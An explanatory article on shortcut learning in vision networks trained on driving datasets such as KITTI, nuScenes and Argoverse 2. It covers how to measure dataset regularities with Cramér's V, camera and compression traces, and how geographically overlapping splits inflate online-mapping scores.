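# Shortcut learning in vision models trained on driving datasets

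## What a shortcut is and which driving datasets the question concerns

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a benchmark with a rule that works only because of a regularity in the benchmark's data. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph. They found that it treated a refrigerator on the road as flat ground and detected an obstacle only after they added a dark shadow underneath.

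The network had learned from photographs in which nearly every car has such a shadow beneath it. Testing it on similar photographs could not have revealed the problem, because the cars in those have shadows too. Most benchmarks for driving networks use test images that resemble the training images, so researchers need separate tests to find out what a network has learned.

### Four nested sets of rules

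The usual definition of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Every trained network, they say, follows a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and they sort the possible rules into four sets, each inside the one before. Their example is a small network that has to classify pictures as stars or moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

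The outermost set contains all possible rules, including useless ones. For example, the rule "answer star whenever there is a white pixel" can't tell the two shapes apart, because both contain white pixels.

The rules that fit the training data lie inside it. Some fit by memorising individual pictures and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting.

A smaller set of rules also passes an in-distribution test, meaning a test on data drawn in the same way as the training data. In the example, at least three rules pass: classifying by shape, by location, and by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). No in-distribution test can distinguish between them, however large.

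The innermost set contains the rules that also pass an out-of-distribution test, in which some regularity of the training data no longer holds. If the stars and moons can appear anywhere and at any size, only the rule based on shape passes. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution test. The network in the example had learned to classify by location, so its accuracy fell to chance when location stopped being informative.

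A benchmark score can therefore show that a rule belongs to the third set, but not that it is in the innermost one. Which rules belong to the innermost set also depends on what people want from the network, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. For example, steering by painted lane markings is a good rule for a car that will only use marked roads.

Architecture also has some effect on which shortcuts a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. But MonoDepth is convolutional and still estimates distance mainly from an object's vertical position in the frame.

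### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it falls by the same amount whether the network identified the star by its shape or by its corner of the picture. The network can therefore reduce its loss using any cue, meaning any feature of the input that carries information about the answer. With the most common classification loss, learning also tends to stop once the network has found one simple predictor, because when it already classifies the training examples correctly, little error remains to push it towards a second cue.

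When two cues both predict the label, a network usually relies on the one that is easier to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset to measure this preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image places a handwritten digit above a small photograph. In one class the digit is a zero and the photograph shows a car; in the other the digit is a one and the photograph shows a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so they are nearly enough to tell the classes apart.

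Four standard networks trained on the stacked images reached 100% accuracy. The experimenters then shuffled the photographs among the test images while leaving the digits in place, and the outputs hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, accuracy fell to chance, because the networks were using only the digits.

The digit was a perfect cue, so ignoring the photograph did not lower accuracy on the ordinary test. In a further experiment, relying on a simple cue did lower accuracy. The inputs were lists of numbers in which the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy and several more complicated cues each allowed 100%. The networks ignored the complicated cues and settled at about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, the same networks learned the complicated ones and reached 100%.

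In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that the word "simple" tends to conflate: predictivity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They gave networks one cue that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 85% of the time but 64 times larger in magnitude, then compared the networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data. The networks relied on the larger, less predictive cue more than the best classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Purely linear networks showed almost none of it.

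In a version with images, where availability meant size, a network relied more on a large coloured shape than on a smaller one that predicted the answer better. That is a little worrying for driving, where road, sky and buildings fill most of the frame and a distant pedestrian covers a few dozen pixels. Colour seems to be another easy cue. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which networks relied on colour over scale, scale over shape, and shape over orientation, whatever the architecture.

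It is tempting to suppose that more data would cure all this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason to expect a cure at first and a relapse later. They model a network as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's mistakes cost. A complicated rule has a high L and a low D. It overtakes a simple one when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the complicated rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the switch comes at 100,000 examples.

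With little data, the network learns a crude shortcut, and with more data it moves to the intended rule if that rule predicts better. But the dataset may also contain an intricate cue that predicts better still and holds only in the places where the data was collected. With enough examples, learning that cue becomes worthwhile too. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of coloured digits, each with a watermark from a set specific to the image's environment. The dataset sizes at which real networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. In the watermark experiments, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, then declined as the networks came to rely on the watermarks. A street that recurs throughout a driving dataset could plausibly serve as the same kind of cue.

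All of these experiments use toy data with two or three cleanly separable cues. A street scene has hundreds of partly informative cues, and a network may blend them. Marty and colleagues saw such blending near the switching points even in their toy data. The experiments show that the preference for easy cues is strong and general, but one has to measure how much it affects a given driving network.

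### Cues, shortcuts and leakage

People also often use the word shortcut for a cue that is valid under known conditions, or for test material that has leaked into the training set.

Vertical position in the image is a good example of a conditionally valid cue. On a flat road, an object whose foot appears y pixels below the horizon stands at a distance of

Z = f × Y / y,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and Y is its height above the road. This is ordinary geometry, and it gives the right distance for any object, familiar or not, as long as the road is flat and the camera's height and tilt are known. The cameras in KITTI, the dataset behind MonoDepth, all sat 1.65 metres above the road, according to Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*. Suppose a network has absorbed that height as a constant. On a car with its camera at 1.10 metres, it would place an obstacle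 20 metres away at 30 metres. The cue is the same in both cases. The rule that uses it is sound if someone guarantees the mounting height, and a shortcut if the network is supposed to work on other cars.

Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on what the network does with it and where people intend to use the network. An engineer can write down the conditions that a cue like vertical position depends on and check them before the car is driven, but nobody had written down any conditions for the shadow under a car.

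Leakage is a fault in the test that occurs when test material, or something nearly identical, also appears in the training set. Examples include neighbouring frames from one drive and the same junction filmed on two different days. A network can then score well by recalling the answer. Splitting the data properly removes leakage and lowers the inflated score, but it doesn't remove shortcuts such as relying on the shadows under cars, which appear in any split of KITTI. The two problems overlap when training and test scenes share streets. A network can then learn to recognise a street and recall its layout, a shortcut that works on the benchmark because of leakage but fails in the next town.

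### The tasks

Six tasks come up repeatedly in research on driving networks:

- Depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel of an image.
- Segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian.
- 2D detection draws a rectangle around each object in the image.
- 3D detection places a box around each object in space, with a position, a size and a heading.
- Online mapping draws lane lines, kerbs and crossings around the car from its current sensor readings.
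- Planning outputs the path that the vehicle should take over the next few seconds, and the network (or part of a network) that does it is the planner.

### The datasets

For shortcuts, the important facts about a dataset are which car recorded it, on which streets, and in which weeks of the year. KITTI is the extreme case. Geiger and colleagues recorded it with one Volkswagen station wagon, in and around one city, in daylight on five days, and did not change the sensor setup between those days.

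Later datasets widened the range. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded in 50 cities over several months but deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, added night and rain, a second continent and driving on the left. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, chose six American cities partly because traffic differs between them. Miami, for example, has 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds as Detroit in winter. The daylight entries for Cityscapes and Argoverse 2 below come from a comparison of driving datasets in *CROWD* (2026), a paper on a collection of dashcam footage.

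| Dataset | Where | When and in what conditions | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings, Germany | 26 September to 3 October 2011; daytime | Two grey and two colour cameras, 1.65 m above the road, on one car |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly in Germany | Spring, summer and autumn; daytime; no heavy rain or snow | One stereo pair behind the windscreen, 22 cm apart |
| nuScenes | Boston (55% of annotated frames) and three districts of Singapore | Released in full in March 2019; 11.6% night, 19.4% rain | Six cameras around the car, on two cars with identical layouts |
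| Argoverse 2 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington | Published in 2023; day and night, from snow to sun | Seven cameras around the car and a stereo pair |

None of the four datasets varies the camera setup much. Even nuScenes, which was recorded on two continents, uses a single arrangement of cameras. A network trained on it may therefore work in a new city but fail on a car whose cameras are arranged differently.

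The datasets also differ in how their makers split them. Cordts and colleagues split Cityscapes by city, so no city appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Wilson and colleagues split the 1,000 scenes of the Argoverse 2 camera data at random into sets of 700, 150 and 150. A random split can put two scenes from the same street in different sets. In nuScenes, the 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds come from only 84 recordings, about twelve scenes per recording, so how those scenes are divided between training and test sets matters a good deal.

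Three more resources are used mainly for planning. nuPlan contains 1,500 hours of driving from four cities (*NuPlan*, 2021). NAVSIM is a benchmark built on nuPlan recordings. CARLA is a simulator, so its scenes have no recording date, and the experimenter chooses the camera position, the weather and what is in the road.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A planner can be tested in two ways. In an open-loop test, it receives the sensor data of a recorded drive up to some moment and outputs a path, and the score compares that path with the one the human driver took. The most common score is the L2 error, the distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions, averaged over the next few seconds. The planner's output does not affect the input it receives next, because every frame comes from the recording, in which a human kept the car in its lane.

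In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planner's path, and the planner's next input reflects the car's new position. Suppose a planner drifts 20 centimetres to the right every second. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path at every frame, so the errors look small, but in a closed-loop test the car is two metres off after ten seconds.

*NuPlan* lists other weaknesses of open-loop scoring. The surrounding vehicles cannot react to the planner, and when a driver could reasonably overtake or stay behind, a distance score counts only the choice that driver made as correct.

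*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) compares several planners on nuPlan. The learned planners did very well in open loop but struggled in closed loop, where a simple hand-written rule for following the car ahead scored best. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-written rule because the simulated traffic followed a similar one. Even so, it would be unwise to infer driving ability from an open-loop score, because the planner only encounters situations that a competent human driver produced. The test is therefore in-distribution and does not measure how the planner handles situations that its own driving would create.

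NAVSIM lies in between. It scores a planned path in a short simulation on recorded scenes, during which the planner receives no new images. Its PDM score, from 0 to 100, combines measures of collisions, road departures, progress and comfort.

### What establishes a shortcut

A poor result in a new city, or an odd output on an edited photograph, is often taken as proof of a shortcut. Each is only part of the case. Three findings are needed together:

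1. The cue predicts the answer in the training data.
2. The network's output follows the cue when the intended evidence is held fixed.
3. Performance falls where the cue no longer goes with the answer.

A network may not use a cue even when it is predictive. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the photographs predicted the class almost perfectly, but the networks never used them. It is still worth measuring a cue's strength first, since a network gains nothing from a cue that carries no information. Cordts and colleagues did this kind of check on Cityscapes by ignoring the test images and predicting, at each pixel, the class most common there in the training set. This scored roughly 10% on a measure of overlap averaged over 19 classes. Position in the frame alone therefore predicts most classes poorly, although such an average can hide a strong link for one or two of them, the road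 being the obvious candidate.

The second finding is that the network uses the cue. Establishing this requires a controlled change, in this case moving the star to where the moons used to be without changing its shape. This finding alone does not show that anything is wrong, because a planner that slows down when the brake lights ahead come on is also using a cue, and is right to do so.

The third finding shows that the reliance does harm, but it doesn't identify the cause on its own, because a new city brings new vegetation, new road paint and perhaps a new camera all at once. The test also needs inputs that have a correct answer. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs and tested on white noise. The data have shifted, but white noise has no correct output, so the test can't show that the network failed.

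Someone starting from a trained network and a benchmark score would sensibly begin with the tests that need no new images and leave the expensive ones until there is a definite suspicion to check:

1. Measure the regularities in the dataset. This includes how well each suspected cue predicts the answer alone, and the geographic overlap, which is the share of test scenes recorded within a few metres of a training scene.
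2. Divide the data again so that no place appears in both training and test sets (a geographically disjoint split), retrain, and compare the scores.
3. For a planner, take the camera images away and leave only the ego status, which is the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and turning rate. If the score barely moves, the images were contributing little to it.
4. Change one cue at a time, using matched pairs of inputs that are identical except for one feature. In depth estimation the feature might be an object's position or size, and in recognition its surroundings, colour, texture or shadow.
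5. Look for cues that nobody has suspected. Attribution maps show which pixels most influenced an output, according to some method, and probes are small classifiers that show what information a network's internal activity contains.
6. Put a visible hazard in the planner's way and see whether the path changes, in closed loop if possible.
7. After any attempt to remove a shortcut, repeat the test that exposed it, and add one that the repair was not designed to pass.

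## Measuring the regularities that a dataset offers

The first step uses only the images, their labels and whatever the recording team logged about the camera and the weather, so it doesn't require a trained driving network. The tester lists every feature that a model might use as a shortcut, then measures how well each one predicts the label by itself. For an obstacle detector, the list might include the shadow under an object, its height in the frame, its surroundings, the time of day, and the compression settings of the image file.

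### Scoring a single cue

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical variables go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of examples, and k is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer. χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the cells in a cross-tabulation of the two variables. The observed value is the cell's actual count, and the expected value is the count it would hold if the variables were unrelated.

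Take an invented example with 1,000 image patches, half showing the foot of an obstacle and half showing bare road:

| | Dark lower edge | No dark lower edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Road | 20 | 480 | 500 |

If shadow and obstacle were unrelated, every cell would hold 250 patches. Each actual count differs from that by 230, which adds 230² / 250 = 211.6 to χ². The total over the four cells is 846.4, so V is √0.8464 = 0.92. The rule "dark edge means obstacle" is right for 960 of the 1,000 patches, or 96%.

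Suppose obstacles make up only one patch in a hundred, which is closer to a real street. The rule is still right 96% of the time, but always answering "road" would be right 99% of the time. V drops to 0.42, and four out of five dark-edged patches are now road. It is therefore best to compute V on the mix of examples the network trains on, and to compare a rule's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer.

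V and the rule's accuracy depend on the road patches as much as on the obstacles. If trees shade the street so that 200 of the original 500 road patches have a dark edge, V falls to 0.60 and the rule's accuracy falls to 78%, even though the obstacles are unchanged.

V is also usually slightly above zero for unrelated variables, because random counts rarely match their expected values exactly. The excess grows with the number of categories and shrinks with the number of examples. Shuffling the labels and recomputing V estimates the chance level for a particular dataset.

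For a numeric label such as distance, one can sort the values into bands or train a small model that receives only the cue. Cordts and colleagues did something similar for Cityscapes, predicting each pixel's class from its position alone.

### Naming the dataset

A list of cues omits any that nobody has thought of. A cruder test is to train a classifier to identify which of several datasets an image came from. If the datasets were fair samples of the same world, the classifier would do no better than chance.

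In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a linear classifier to identify which of 12 object-recognition datasets an image came from, using simple descriptions of 1,000 images from each. It was correct for 39% of new images, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. The datasets had different purposes, and some favoured city scenes or professional photographs, so they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five of the datasets. The classifier was correct for 61% of these, against 20% by chance. The car pictures also differed between datasets. For example, Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

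They also found that the classifiers used before neural networks performed worse on datasets other than their own. Car classifiers averaged 53.4 out of 100 on test images from their own dataset and 27.5 on images from the others. One reason they give is that a dataset defines a car partly by its examples of what is not a car, as the shaded road patches did above.

Deep networks are very good at identifying which dataset an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) chose three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp, because they seemed hard to tell apart. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection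 and treated them as separate datasets. The network could memorise such samples when they were small, but it did no better than chance on new images, so the 84.7% must come from real differences between the collections.

Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Liu and He thought the differences lay largely in content, because accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they blurred the images, added noise or changed the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the accuracy to the images' original size in pixels. The collections contain images of different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou fed meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels to three networks trained on the photographs, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp,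 where that size is common.

In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, slightly better than on the photographs. This is weaker evidence than the texture test, because the differences still contain object outlines. Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the photographs by content without using the dataset names, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. But a simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 67%, so content probably matters more than the grouping suggests.

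In *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to identify which of five datasets used for lane detection an image came from (ApolloScape, BDD100K, CULane, Mapillary or TuSimple). They took 6,000 images from each. The network usually identified the right dataset, but did so less often when they replaced half the images in CULane and TuSimple with synthetic ones.

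In the most carefully controlled test on traffic images, Laroca, Santos and colleagues (2022, *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition*) cropped number plates from four Brazilian and four Chinese datasets. Within each country, they kept only plates with the same layout and background colour, and they straightened every crop so that the camera angle would not reveal the source dataset. They also kept all images of the same plate in the same part of the split. A network with only three convolutional layers still identified the source dataset for 95.2% of the Brazilian plates and 95.9% of the Chinese ones, where chance was 25%.

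The network was right more than 97% of the time on two datasets from the same Brazilian state, and equally good on two from the same Chinese province, so it probably wasn't relying on regional letters. It did best on datasets recorded with fixed cameras, which suggests that it was detecting something about how each team took its pictures.

Naming tests show that a network could recognise where an image came from, but not whether this would help with the actual task. That depends on whether the labels also differ between sources. For example, if half the images from one city contain cyclists and hardly any from another do, recognising the city helps a network predict whether an image contains cyclists.

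### Traces of the camera and the image file

Some of the cues that distinguish datasets are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether the marks that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels correlate with what the picture shows. They began with JPEG compression, which has a quality setting and an option to store colour more coarsely than brightness. V between these settings and the object class was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k.

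These values are tiny, and part of each may be noise. With about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, an uncorrected V would be about 0.03 even if compression and content were unrelated. With 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, it would be about 0.04. Correcting for this lowers both values, but the association is still stronger in ImageNet-21k.

Stojnić and colleagues used two measures to test whether such a weak cue affects a network. The first was how well a linear classifier could learn to predict the metadata, such as the compression setting, from the internal features of the trained, frozen network. For a standard network trained on ImageNet-1k, the classifier picked the right one of six compression settings 37.3% of the time and the right one of three resizing settings 63.4% of the time, compared with about 17% and 33% for guessing.

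A network may carry this information without using it to recognise objects, so the second measure is how much the metadata interferes with recognition. The experimenters classify each test image by finding the labelled images whose features are most similar. In one version of the test, the images of the correct class share the test image's compression setting and all the others have a different one. In the other version, the images of the wrong classes share the setting instead. A network unaffected by compression would score the same in both versions, so the gap between the two accuracies measures the interference. For the same standard network, the gap was 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing.

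In the camera version of the test, the network must find a photograph of the same subject taken with a different kind of camera. The decoys come from either the same kind of camera as the query or a different kind. The gap between these two conditions was 3.5 points.

Networks trained on ImageNet-21k scored higher on both measures than those trained on ImageNet-1k, in all four architectures tested. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also created the correlation themselves. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each class in ImageNet-1k, and recompressed every training image. Each image received its class's setting with a chosen probability, and a random setting otherwise. V was roughly equal to that probability, so they could raise V from 0 to 1.

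With no correlation, the compression setting was almost impossible to predict from the network's features. As the correlation grew, the setting became easier to predict and distraction increased. Accuracy on the original test images barely changed at first, then fell substantially. But accuracy rose when the experimenters recompressed the test images by the same scheme as the training images, so an in-distribution test would have rated the most damaged network best.

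Training on correlated compression also made it easier to predict resizing, camera make and aperture from the features, so the network seems to have become more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general. Tying a few whole classes completely to a setting had more effect than tying a fraction of the images in every class. Because V averages over all the classes, it can hide a few that the cue identifies completely, so it is worth checking the rows of the table as well.

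Natural correlations can be much stronger than those in ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of about 40 million web images with camera data into 6,238 topics. For instance, football pictures tend to have long focal lengths, and pictures of birds and of kitchens differ in exposure time. The researchers trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, with V at 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396. Distraction was highest in the networks trained on the subset with the strongest correlation, and recognition was best in those trained on the subset with the weakest. The results for metadata prediction were less clear.

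None of these experiments used driving data. In a dataset recorded by one car, every image passes through the same lens and the same compression, so the traces they leave can't separate one class from another. Exposure is an exception because it varies with the light, and therefore with whatever else changes after dark. The other traces become a concern when the training images come from several fleets.

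### Data pooled from several sources

The closest study of pooling comes from research on robot arms. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings that many laboratories made separately. In a simulated scene, the researchers told three control networks trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's data. All three went for a can of Coke instead, a task from another laboratory's data.

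Xing and colleagues trace this behaviour to two properties of the collection. Each sub-dataset has little variety, with similar scenes filmed from similar positions, and the sub-datasets differ greatly from one another. They measure both properties with features from pretrained vision networks. Diversity is high when two random images from the same sub-dataset are usually far apart in feature space, and disparity is high when images from different sub-datasets are usually far apart. Compared with ordinary image collections, the robot data formed small, separate clusters.

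A short calculation shows why this produces shortcuts. Let u be what the task depends on, such as the target object, and v something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose that u and v are unrelated within each of two equally large sub-datasets, but the two share no objects and no viewpoints. The association between u and v in the pooled data, measured from 0 to 1 by normalised mutual information, is then

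4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of objects and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets, in bits. If each has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the association is perfect, so the viewpoint gives away the object. With four equally common objects and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the association falls to a third. A second result in the paper gives an upper limit on the association that falls as the sub-datasets come to share more objects or viewpoints.

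Xing and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The arm succeeded 20% of the time and often went for the object that had been paired with the current viewpoint in training. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the error no longer appeared. More variety was not always enough. In simulation, when they raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, success in the swapped test dropped to zero.

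Driving datasets certainly differ in their sensor setups. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that nuScenes, KITTI and the robotaxi company Waymo's dataset range from 32 to 64 laser beams and from surround cameras to front cameras only. A network could probably tell from almost any frame which fleet recorded it.

The contents overlap much more than in the robot data. Every fleet films cars, pedestrians and lane markings, and a recording of traffic contains more variety than one of a laboratory table. If the fleets filmed the same things in the same proportions, recognising the fleet would not help a model predict what is in a frame, however different the cameras were. The risk of a shortcut comes from differences in proportion. In another invented example, one fleet has low cameras and cyclists in 30% of its frames, while a second, equally large fleet has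 high cameras and cyclists in 2%. Camera height is constant within each fleet, so it cannot predict anything there, but in the pooled data V between camera height and cyclists is 0.38.

The labels can also differ by fleet. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) uses 3 object classes in Waymo, 10 in nuScenes and 22 in Argoverse 2. Pooling these datasets without reconciling their class lists would teach the network that certain classes never occur in images from a Waymo car. The usual remedy is a shared list, which *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) uses for KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. The datasets also differ in size. After filtering, the transfer study had 1.93 million training objects from Argoverse 2 and 0.12 million from nuScenes.

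So the mechanism should apply to pooled driving data, probably in a milder form. A sensible precaution is to compute V both within each fleet and over the whole pool, and to treat any cue that is much stronger in the pool as suspect.

### Regularities in driving datasets

Some of the most important regularities in driving data are constants, which V cannot measure. For example, KITTI's cameras were always 1.65 metres above the road. A variable with only one value has k = 1, so the formula for V divides by zero. A network can still learn a rule that depends on the constant, as the earlier example of the lower-mounted camera showed, so it helps to list a dataset's constants separately.

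Camera pitch, the up-and-down tilt, belongs on that list if it hardly changes. Suppose a camera at KITTI's height has a focal length of 700 pixels. On a flat road, an object 20 metres away touches the ground about 58 pixels below the horizon. A tilt of one degree moves the picture by about 12 pixels, so a network that still used the old horizon would put the object at 16.5 or 25 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Calibration files and the position of the horizon show how much tilt the training images contain.

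Focal length can matter just as much. Jaipuria and colleagues got good depth estimates on nuScenes with the help of simulated images once they matched the simulated camera to the real one. When they mixed in KITTI, which uses a different camera, training failed completely.

Light and weather vary in most recent datasets, but often across only a few drives. Night makes up 11.6% of nuScenes, which comes from 84 recordings. If the same share of recordings was made at night, the night images come from about ten drives, and anything peculiar to those drives is correlated with darkness. A tester should therefore count recordings as well as frames, because thousands of frames from one evening are close to a single observation.

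TuSimple is even narrower and covers only motorways in daylight. A lane detector that Jaipuria and colleagues trained on it scored 85.6% on its own test images and 3.2% on CULane, which includes cities, country roads and night. Adding artificial night images raised the CULane score only to 6.7%, and adding artificial clouds raised it only to 7.5%. The type of road and the small training set (3,268 images, against 88,880 in CULane) probably account for more of the gap than the daylight does.

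The basic tool for object positions is a map for each class that shows how often it occurs at each pixel. Class co-occurrence takes the same kind of table as the shadow example, with rows for whether a scene contains, say, a bicycle and columns for whether it contains a rider. Plain frequencies are worth tabulating too. In one of the Brazilian datasets that Laroca and colleagues used, the letter O occurs 746 times and Q only 135 times, because of how the state assigns plates. A network that answered O whenever it couldn't tell the two apart would be right 85% of the time. Manoeuvres can be just as uneven. *RoCA* (2025), a paper on planning across cities, reports that only 689 of roughly 6,000 nuScenes validation samples require a turn.

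### Why a strong correlation is not enough

A high V identifies a cue that a network could use, but V does not measure how easily a network can extract it. The network may ignore the cue and use an easier one, as happened with the photographs in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

A low V doesn't rule out a cue as a shortcut either. The association between compression and content in ImageNet-1k is close to the noise, yet compression still shifted the accuracy of a network trained on that dataset by 2.7 points. V is useful for deciding what to test first. But in the shadow example, it would be 0.92 whether a network relied on the shadows or had never learned to detect them. The only way to find out which is to change the shadows and see how the output responds.

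## Testing at places absent from the training data

To test whether a network relies on recognising streets, an experimenter can retrain it on a geographically disjoint split, in which none of the test streets appear in the training data. Retraining is used here because an experimenter can't edit a whole street out of a photograph the way they can a shadow.

The risk is clearest in online mapping, where a network that recognises a junction from its training data could draw the lane lines there without detecting any in the current images.

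### How a split by time repeats places

Driving datasets are usually split by time, with each sequence of frames kept whole so that neighbouring frames don't end up in both training and test data. This works reasonably well for detecting cars and pedestrians, because most of them will have moved by the next drive. But kerbs and lane lines stay where they are, and the recording cars pass the same streets repeatedly, so the same kerbs and lane lines can appear in both sets.

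Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, established how much this matters for online mapping. nuScenes covers only about 5 km² and Argoverse 2 about 17 km², so repeated visits are hard to avoid. To measure the geographic overlap, one places all recording positions in the same map coordinates, finds the distance from each test sample to the nearest training sample, and counts how many distances fall within a chosen radius r:

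overlap(r) = (test samples with a training sample within r) / (all test samples)

Lilja and colleagues found that 79.4% of nuScenes validation samples and 85.5% of its test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, the figures were 45.0% for validation and 41.9% for test.

The radius matters because a small one can miss places that the network has effectively seen. With a 5-metre radius, a test frame from the opposite carriageway, 8 metres from the nearest training frame, doesn't count as overlap, although both frames may show the same junction. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead compared all the ground within 30 metres of the car in each set, and found that 85% of the nuScenes validation area also lay in the training area, against 54% for Argoverse 2. Overlap is best reported at several radii, including one as large as the area the network has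 to map.

### Drawing a disjoint split

Simply deleting the test samples that overlap leaves too few. In NAVSIM, only about 1,260 of 12,146 test scenes would survive a 4-metre limit. The alternative is to divide the whole dataset again, which Lilja and colleagues did roughly as follows:

1. Pool all the samples, including the official test set if its labels are public.
2. Mark regions on the map of each city, noting whether they are residential, commercial or industrial.
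3. Assign whole regions to the training, validation and test sets in the desired proportions (here 70%, 15% and 15%), so that every city and every type of area appears in each set.
4. Check that weather, time of day and the frequency of each kind of object are similar across the sets, and reassign regions if they aren't.
5. Where a sequence crosses a border between regions, cut it there and keep both parts in order.
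6. Compute the overlap again.

The new split reduced the overlap to about 1% for nuScenes and to zero for Argoverse 2. Some frames near the borders still cover some of the same ground as training frames, because a mapping network predicts about 30 metres ahead. Lilja and colleagues therefore scored the networks again, excluding samples less than 60 metres from a training sample, and the results hardly changed.

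Smaller regions make the sets easier to balance but create more borders. In 2020, Roddick and Cipolla divided nuScenes by location into large neighbourhoods of similar appearance, which left each set with less variety. A coarser test holds out whole cities. The result depends heavily on which city is held out, so Lilja and colleagues repeated the test with different cities and averaged the scores.

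### What mapping networks lose

Yuan and colleagues had already shown that the official splits inflated the scores. They used Roddick and Cipolla's split for nuScenes, made their own for Argoverse 2, and retrained three mapping networks. On the new nuScenes split, the score of their own network fell from 62.9 to 33.9, and that of MapTR, an older network, fell from 48.7 to 20.9.

These scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of a true line of the same class. Average precision combines the share of predicted lines that are correct with the share of true lines that the network found. The score is the mean of average precision over the classes and over distance limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

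Lilja and colleagues tested more networks, using splits that had less remaining overlap and included a separate test set. The best camera-only network on nuScenes, MapTRv2, dropped from 72.7 to 26.2. On Argoverse 2, it dropped only from 65.3 to 55.2. The average loss was more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area and more cities.

Another experiment by Lilja and colleagues makes it unlikely that most of this drop comes from the new test streets being harder. nuScenes has labels for only some of its frames, but the map and the car's position provide map labels for the rest, so the team could train MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives. This raised the validation score by 24.9 points on the original split, where the evaluation included streets seen in training. On the disjoint split, where it didn't, the gain was at most 0.7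 points. Adding the validation streets to the training set, which gave about a fifth more data, improved the test score on the disjoint split by 2.5 points.

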